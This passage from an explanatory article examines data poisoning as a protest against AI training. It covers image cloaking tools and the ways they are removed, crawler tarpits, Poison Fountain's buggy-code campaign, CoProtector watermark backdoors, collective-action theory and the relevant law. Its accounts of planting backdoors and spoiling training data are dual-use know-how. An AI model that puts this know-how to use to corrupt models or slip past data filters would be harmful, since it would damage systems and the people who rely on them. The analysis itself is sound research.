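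This differs from the gibberish backdoor in language models, where about 250 documents were enough regardless of the size of the corpus. Every unpoisoned picture of a dog counteracts the poison, whereas ordinary text doesn't counteract the backdoor because its trigger is so rare.

The larger models had already trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the 2% rule held at that scale, poisoning one concept from scratch would take nearly 20,000 images, though a rarer subject would take far fewer. The rule comes from a training set of one million images, and Shan and colleagues didn't test whether it holds at the larger scale.

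### The artist has to move first

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that once someone has copied an image, its owner can't improve the protection on that copy. The person training a model can wait for a better model or design a countermeasure, then go back to the old images, so the protection has to work against every future method. The same argument applies to all of these tools.

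Fawkes and LowKey are tools that alter photographs to confuse face recognition. In one study, an ordinary model made errors on 55–77% of new photographs of a person protected by these tools, compared with 8% for an unprotected person. The researchers then ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained a model on the altered images. This model recognised protected people as well as unprotected ones.

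People training models could also defeat the protection by waiting for newer models. A 2021 update to Fawkes caused errors every time in the model it was designed for, but it failed against two newer kinds of model. Someone who had protected half their photographs with the old version and half with the new one got almost no benefit, because the error rate was only 6%. A single unprotected photograph could also greatly weaken the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there can't be an arms race, because new protection doesn't help old pictures.

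Art differs from faces in ways that help the artist. A face changes slowly, but more than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed during their career, and half of those worried less about theft of their old style. A face-recognition model only has to choose the right name, so a little leftover confusion may not matter, whereas in an image generator it shows up in the picture. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator to resist Glaze, its pictures got worse, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time.

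Shan and colleagues nevertheless conceded that they were "under no illusion" that Glaze would last, and described it as a first step while artists wait for laws and regulation.

### Simple ways around Glaze

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that Glaze was easier to defeat than its makers' tests suggested. They tried four ways of weakening Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The most effective added random noise to the protected image, then ran it through an ordinary program for enlarging pictures, which removed the noise and much of the protection.

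They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 images by each of ten artists. Crowdworkers then compared its pictures with those of a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The score was

success rate = judgements that preferred the model trained on protected art / all judgements

so 50% would mean that the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% would mean that it worked very well. With the noise-and-enlarge method, the median artist's score was about 40% or higher for all three tools. An imitator who tried all four methods and kept the best picture each time did about as well as one with unprotected art, or better.

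Glaze also performed poorly when nobody tried to defeat it. When Hönig and colleagues used a common fine-tuning program slightly different from the one in the original tests, the imitators' success rate was already 30%. An artist can't know which program an imitator will choose, so this weakness is at least as damaging as the deliberate attacks.

This evidence has some limits. The judges weren't artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to help show the tools' weaknesses. But the judgement of ordinary viewers matters if they are the ones who buy the pictures. Some of the ten artists also kept much more protection than others, but an artist can't check before posting how much protection will remain.

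The makers of Glaze released version 2.1 in response, which protects against the specific methods in the study. It can't protect copies that people downloaded earlier, and someone may find a way around it too.

### LightShed and the 2026 tests

A large developer would first have to find the altered images among millions of ordinary ones. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to do this. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, it relies on the fact that protective changes are more regular than the pictures that contain them. LightShed trains a program to ignore the picture and reconstruct only the protective pattern, δ̂. It then measures the pattern's entropy, roughly how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed labels the image as protected and calculates

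cleaned image = x − δ̂

The 2025 paper reports that this works well against several kinds of protection, including Glaze and image changes like those Nightshade makes, even when an artist combines them. It suggests that toolmakers try less regular patterns, which would be harder to reconstruct.

A person copying one artist may not need a special program to remove the protection from images. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, asked general-purpose image models to clean up protected pictures. They tested six kinds of protection, including watermarks and a defence against deepfakes, but only one of them, Mist, protects against style copying.

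In one test, researchers fine-tuned an older version of Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the resulting pictures. When the paintings were first cleaned with FLUX, an open image model, the figure was 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method designed to remove such protection. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the first guess for only 4.1% of the pictures, so the imitation was far from perfect by this measure.

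A second test used photographs of cats. People compared pictures from a model trained on unprotected photographs with pictures from models trained on cleaned ones. When OpenAI's GPT Image 1 did the cleaning, they usually preferred the cleaned version, at least for how well it showed a cat. When LightShed was used to remove Mist, they preferred the unprotected version over 85% of the time. But they showed no significant preference between the unprotected version and one trained on photographs with Mist left in place, so Mist may have had little effect in this test to begin with. Only 15 people took part in that last comparison.

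Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protection that would survive their method by running an image model repeatedly while computing the changes. For the deepfake defence, this protected only 17% of the images. They didn't test Glaze or Nightshade, but more capable image models removed more protection, and general image models are improving for reasons unrelated to removing protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues predicted this pattern.

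### Music, voice and video

Researchers have proposed similar protection for audio and video. Hönig and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Gokul and Dubnov for making audio datasets unlearnable, and another group's work on protecting a video's style. They expect both to have the same weakness as image protection, because a musician, for example, can't change a recording after someone has downloaded it. They didn't test any audio tools, so their success rates for images shouldn't be applied to songs or voices.

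### Is it enough to make scraping more expensive?

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade gives developers a reason to respect artists' requests not to train on their work, though they don't claim that it can never be removed. A developer who ignored those requests would have to check millions or billions of images, and one who missed the poison might have to go back to an older model. If the developer found the poisoned images and left them out, the artists would have what they asked for. Shan and colleagues hope that this will encourage developers to pay for licences instead.

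The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to find and clean the images. In the 2023 tests, two ordinary filters each caught only 47% of Nightshade images, while wrongly discarding 10% of clean ones. But if a detector like LightShed is accurate enough, the job could take relatively little computing. Suppose it checks 100 images a second on one graphics processor. A billion images would take about 2,800 processor-hours, less than 2% of the 150,000 needed to train the first version of Stable Diffusion.

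Cleaning every image with a general image model would take much more processor time. At two seconds each, a billion images would take about 556,000 processor-hours, nearly four times as many as training that model. But if the detector flagged only one image in a thousand, cleaning those would take about 560 hours. These speeds are assumptions, but they show that cleaning protected images would be practical if a developer could find them quickly. Poisoning then wouldn't even keep the artist's images out of the training data.

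Someone copying a single artist can clean 20 images in 40 seconds, at two seconds each, so the extra work is hardly an obstacle. The argument that poisoning deters copying by adding work therefore applies best to companies that scrape the whole web. It does little for an artist whose main worry is one imitator with a home computer.

### What one artist gains and what many could do

Glaze can help an artist even if no one else uses it. The benefit is probably modest, since it may only stop an imitator who makes no special effort and uses the kind of program Glaze was designed for. That can still be worthwhile for artists who would post their work anyway, as many do to get commissions. But Glaze can do harm if it persuades someone to post work they would otherwise have kept private. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who post online expected to reduce or remove their online work, or had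 already done so.

One artist using Nightshade has little effect on what a model generates for a common word such as "dog". Rare subjects are easier to poison, and an artist's own name may be among the easiest because few captions contain it. Poisoning that name could make the large model worse at imitating the artist, but only if the developer trains it on enough of the poisoned images with suitable captions.

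Artists could do more damage to a model if many of them poisoned their images. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, a version of Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing almost everything, including people and seashells, which weren't targets. Its score for matching pictures to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 that random noise scores. The attack used only 25,000 poisoned images, and people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

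The comparison makes it look easier than it would be. If the update contained 100,000 clean images, as in the other tests, a fifth of the new images were poisoned. A group of artists can't control that share, because the developer decides what else goes into the update. They would also have to agree on targets, since images that turn dogs into cats would work against images that turn dogs into cars. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies coordinate, with Disney perhaps poisoning "Cinderella" by itself and "mermaid" with others.

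A developer would probably notice such widespread damage before release, because every test picture would come out wrong. It could then restore the previous model and discard the new images, losing the money it spent on the update. Damage to one obscure subject would be easier to miss but would also give the developer less reason to change how it collects images.

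## Can website owners and activists spoil the text that crawlers take?

A website owner can send crawlers to pages that human visitors never see. Owners can't hide changes in an article the way Glaze hides them in a picture, because readers would notice the altered words. Site owners and activists have built several tools that spoil what crawlers collect, though not all of them are meant to damage a model.

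| Tool | What a crawler gets | Main aim | Does it aim to harm a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Endless generated pages | Waste the time of crawlers that ignore robots.txt | Only if the owner adds nonsense text |
| AI Labyrinth | Accurate text unrelated to the site | Waste crawlers' resources and identify them | No |
| Poison Fountain | Code with hidden errors | Damage AI models | Yes |
| CoProtector | Spoiled code beside a public warning | Make developers respect a refusal | Only if they ignore the warning |

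### Crawler traps

Nepenthes, a free program by a pseudonymous coder, Aaron, generates pages full of links that lead only to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link never finishes (404 Media, *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*). It deliberately produces pages slowly, which saves the owner's processing power (Hackaday, *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes*, 2025). Aaron began work on it after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times. He told Ars Technica that he hoped to give robots.txt "teeth" (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). Iocaine, a similar program, also gives crawlers generated text.

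Owners can fill the pages with nonsense from a Markov chain. The simplest kind picks each word with the probability

P(next word | current word) = times the pair appears in a sample text / times the current word appears

If "the" appears 100 times in the sample and "cat" follows it five times, the program writes "cat" after "the" 5% of the time. Neighbouring words fit together, but the sentences mean nothing. Hackaday suggests that such text could hasten model collapse, the decline in quality of models trained on machine-made text, but offers no evidence that the text has affected any model.

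Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a gentler trap. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes how the company adds hidden links to a site's pages when it detects a crawler that ignores the owner's wishes. The links lead to pages about scientific subjects that a language model wrote in advance. Cloudflare wanted the text to be accurate to avoid spreading misinformation. The crawler wastes resources on irrelevant pages and reveals that it is a bot by following links that people can't see. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking, which can prompt a crawler's operator to change tactics.

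Cloudflare still offered its *AI Labyrinth* tool in August 2026. According to the documentation, the tool's links carry a "nofollow" label, so a crawler that obeys such labels should stay out. Cloudflare's announcement gave no figures for how much time or money crawlers lose.

### A billion requests in five months

The best measurements come from *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026). Silvers built a website for an invented company, with tens of billions of possible addresses, and put no limit on how much crawlers could take. The site served a billion requests in five months.

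| Crawler | All requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| Meta's ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |

These numbers show that large crawlers will collect generated pages by the million. They don't show that any crawler broke the rules, because the site didn't block crawlers. The trap used very little of the crawlers' capacity. It drew about 6.7 million requests a day, whereas Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion a day from AI crawlers across its network in March 2025.

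A trap can also use a lot of bandwidth and computing power. The one log entry that Silvers published shows a response of about 23 kilobytes, and a billion responses of that size would total about 23 terabytes. A supporter donated the computing and network capacity, but Alibaba's crawler still overwhelmed the server at one point. Silvers didn't test whether any of the text reached a training corpus.

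### Why bulk nonsense is easy to filter

Common Crawl's page limits would keep most of a trap's pages out of its archive. Other crawlers seem to set limits by host. Sixteen of the invented company's subdomains drew more than 9 million requests each, and Silvers suspects that many crawlers treat each subdomain as a separate website.

The developer can then discard most of what the crawler brings back. A language model assigns Markov text a low probability, and a quality classifier trained on good writing should score it low. Pages on one host tend to get similar scores, so the developer can score a few pages from a trap and drop the rest. The invented company's pages are harder to recognise because a program assembles them from prewritten material. But that material recurs across millions of pages, so software that removes duplicates should catch much of it.

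Any nonsense that got through would probably do little harm. Random errors push a model in many different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Text generated by a Markov chain also lacks the shared trigger that a backdoor needs.

Some activists therefore write more plausible text. Silvers mentions the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, a website of fictional scholarly articles meant to poison both training data and search results. Fluent articles are harder to filter than word salad, but they take more work to write.

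### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks site owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to code that looks normal but contains logic errors and other bugs. The project's website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reports. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that the project has five members. An unnamed source told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies.

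Poison Fountain drew on Souly and colleagues' 250-document result, but that result gives the project little support because its bugs have no common trigger and ordinary code counteracts them. If one in 1,000 examples of a task contains a particular bug, a model that copied the frequencies exactly would write that bug 0.1% of the time. Developers also run code against tests when they build fine-tuning data, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. They could collect Poison Fountain's files and train a filter to recognise them.

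The bugs could do more damage in code for an obscure programming library, where there are few correct examples. But nobody has published evidence that Poison Fountain has affected any model. According to Futurism, it's unclear how many sites will take part or how easily AI companies can remove the data.

### CoProtector and marked repositories

Many programmers publish code under copyleft licences, which let others build on it only if they release the result under the same terms. Some of them objected when GitHub trained its Copilot coding assistant on public code regardless of licence. *CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives them a way to refuse. It adds files of spoiled code to a repository (a project's collection of files), along with a notice to crawlers that the repository is not to be used for training, so AI developers who obey the notice avoid the spoiled code.

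CoProtector can spoil code by replacing names with random words, mixing in lines from other functions, or reversing the meaning of a comment so that "save" becomes "delete". It can also plant a watermark, a harmless backdoor that lets the owner check whether a model was trained on the code. Some owners can bluff by posting a notice that their code is poisoned without poisoning it.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 394,471 Java functions with comments. They added poison equal to 0.1% to 100% of the clean set, so "100%" means half of the final data was poisoned. At 10%, a code-search model lost 1.1% to 7.3% of its score, depending on how they spoiled the code. At 100%, it lost 14% to 38%.

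Volunteers would struggle to poison even 10% of the code in a model's training data. Code makes up about 7% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, or 413 billion, so they would have to add about 41 billion tokens of poison and get them past the filters.

The watermark needs much less poison. With an amount equal to 0.1% of the clean set, or about 394 functions, Sun and colleagues could always confirm the watermark with no more than 500 queries. They compared how often the planted response appeared with and without its trigger, then used a *t*-test to check whether chance could explain the difference. Larger amounts sometimes made the watermark harder to confirm, because the models began to give the planted response without the trigger.

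Filtering could lower the search model's performance more than the poison did. At least 36.8% of the examples that two standard detectors discarded were clean. When the poison equalled 10% of the clean set, one detector removed so much good code that the model scored 34.9% lower than one trained on the original data. With the other detector, the score was 8.2% lower. Leaving that kind of poison in lowered the score by 7.3%.

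These detectors and models are old, though. The code generator was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. A current language model could probably recognise a function full of random words by reading it. Sun and colleagues also concede that standard programming tools might detect carelessly made poison. Instead of trying to detect the poison, a developer could skip every marked repository, which is what the owners want.

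### How large does a group have to be?

CoProtector depends on many people acting together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculated how large a group must be to teach a classifier, a model that assigns labels, a chosen association. In their model, a company trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the ordinary data, P* is the group's altered data and α is the group's share of the people who supply data. Each member adds the same signal, such as an unusual symbol, to their own item and changes its label to the one the group wants. Success, S(α), is the chance that the trained classifier gives that label to an ordinary item after someone adds the signal. Hardt and colleagues proved that

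S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Here ξ is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favours another label, and is at most 1. ε is the classifier's distance from the best possible one, and is 0 for a perfect classifier.

Suppose the group supplies 1% of the data, the signal already appears in 0.1% of ordinary items, Δ is 1 and ε is 0. Success is then at least 1 − 99 × 1 × 0.001, or 90.1%. The table shows this guaranteed minimum for other values.

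| Group's share of the data | Signal in 0.1% of ordinary data | Signal in 0.01% of ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

A rarer signal can therefore make up for a smaller group. This fits the results for rare backdoor triggers and for Nightshade, although the proof covers only classifiers. The theory also suggests that a group has a better chance of planting a watermark than of making a model worse at everything.

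Members often can't change the label. If they can only add the signal to items that already have the right label, the guarantee becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

where p is the lowest probability of the target label for any item, given its other features. With p at 10% and the other numbers as in the first example, guaranteed success falls from 90.1% to 10%.

### The résumé experiment

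Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict each person's skills, and inserted a rare symbol every 20 words in the group's résumés. When they also changed the labels, they could control the model's predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, or under 0.5% of the data.

When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the category. The model then included the chosen skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first. Both methods worked better when the model trained for longer.

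In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, so website owners can change the labels simply by changing the words on their pages. But the theory assumes that the company trains on whatever the group supplies. It leaves out crawl limits, filters and post-training, which make poisoning harder for a group of website owners.

### Free riders and rival groups

Even a group that could succeed may never form, because people can benefit without joining. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that an outsider gets a fraction γ of the members' benefit. A selfish person will join only if

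S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, people join once the chance of success passes 40%. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the chance of success would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. This is a serious problem for protest on the web, because if Poison Fountain made crawlers more polite, every site would benefit, including those that had never linked to it.

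Separate groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and finds that the outcome depends on their sizes and how well their aims align. Because real groups rarely know much about each other, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits that each group can calculate with partial knowledge of the others. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines the effects of poor coordination within a small group.

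Other extensions make the theory more realistic. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives guarantees for a limited number of people, whereas the original theory treats the data as a complete distribution. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* studies how the company's choice of training algorithm affects a group's success, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a model.

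### The ethics of poisoning as protest

The first argument for poisoning is that some crawlers take text without the site owner's consent. When a crawler ignores a refusal in robots.txt, the owner still pays for the traffic. Sun and colleagues argue that developers can easily ignore a notice if doing so is neither traceable nor harmful, so ignoring a refusal needs to have some consequence. Hardt and colleagues describe collective action as legitimate behaviour by people whose interests differ from the company's, not as an attack. Workers and artists may have few other ways to influence a company that profits from their data.

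The main objection to poisoning is that it can harm people who had no part in the dispute. A programmer who never scraped anything may accept buggy code from a poisoned assistant and pass the bugs on to the people who use their software. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage from such campaigns. Poisoning could also harm the wrong developers, because a university group that trains on a public crawl can't afford filters as good as a large company's and may end up with more of the poisoned text.

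A developer who trains on unchecked code without permission shares the blame for the result, but that doesn't excuse someone who planted the bugs knowing that strangers might run them.

Whether the poisoning can be defended therefore depends largely on how it works. CoProtector warns developers in advance, and Sun and colleagues say that without the warning it would be an immoral attack on all code models. AI Labyrinth's text is true, so it would do little harm even if a model learned it. Poison Fountain is much harder to defend, because its purpose is to damage models. A member told The Register that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide and that "What's left is weapons." But poisoning future training data doesn't remove the models already in use, and making a model less reliable doesn't necessarily make it safer.

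### What the law says

No court seems to have decided whether people may poison their own text or images, so the answer depends on general laws. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who knowingly transmits information or code and by doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned page is such a transmission and that the resulting model is a damaged program. The page's owner could reply that the crawler requested the page and that they never accessed the developer's computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises similar questions because it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data.

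Intent would matter under both laws. Glaze's aim of protecting an artist's style is easier to defend than Nightshade's aim of damaging a model. A clear warning like CoProtector's would also help the owner. Poison Fountain's stated wish to inflict damage would help a prosecutor. So would the label on Nepenthes, which is "deliberately malicious software", according to flyingpenguin's *Nepenthes*. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had trained on the page and that the page had caused the damage.

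A website's terms can forbid scraping, though the owner may have to prove that the developer agreed to them. A developer's breach could entitle the owner to compensation or a court order, but it wouldn't automatically make poisoning lawful. People who post on someone else's platform must also follow its rules, which may prohibit harmful files.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for machine-readable opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties give website owners grounds to complain without resorting to poisoning. The Act also treats data poisoning as a security risk, and its rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require appropriate measures to prevent and detect it. Those rules give developers some of the responsibility for guarding against poisoning,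 but they don't give anyone permission to poison a developer's data.

Courts have decided related disputes about scraping and copying. In 2022, a US appeals court held that hiQ, an analytics company, probably hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that an exception for scientific research allowed LAION, the group behind LAION-400M, to copy a photographer's picture to build a dataset. None of these rulings addressed what owners may do to their content before others copy it.
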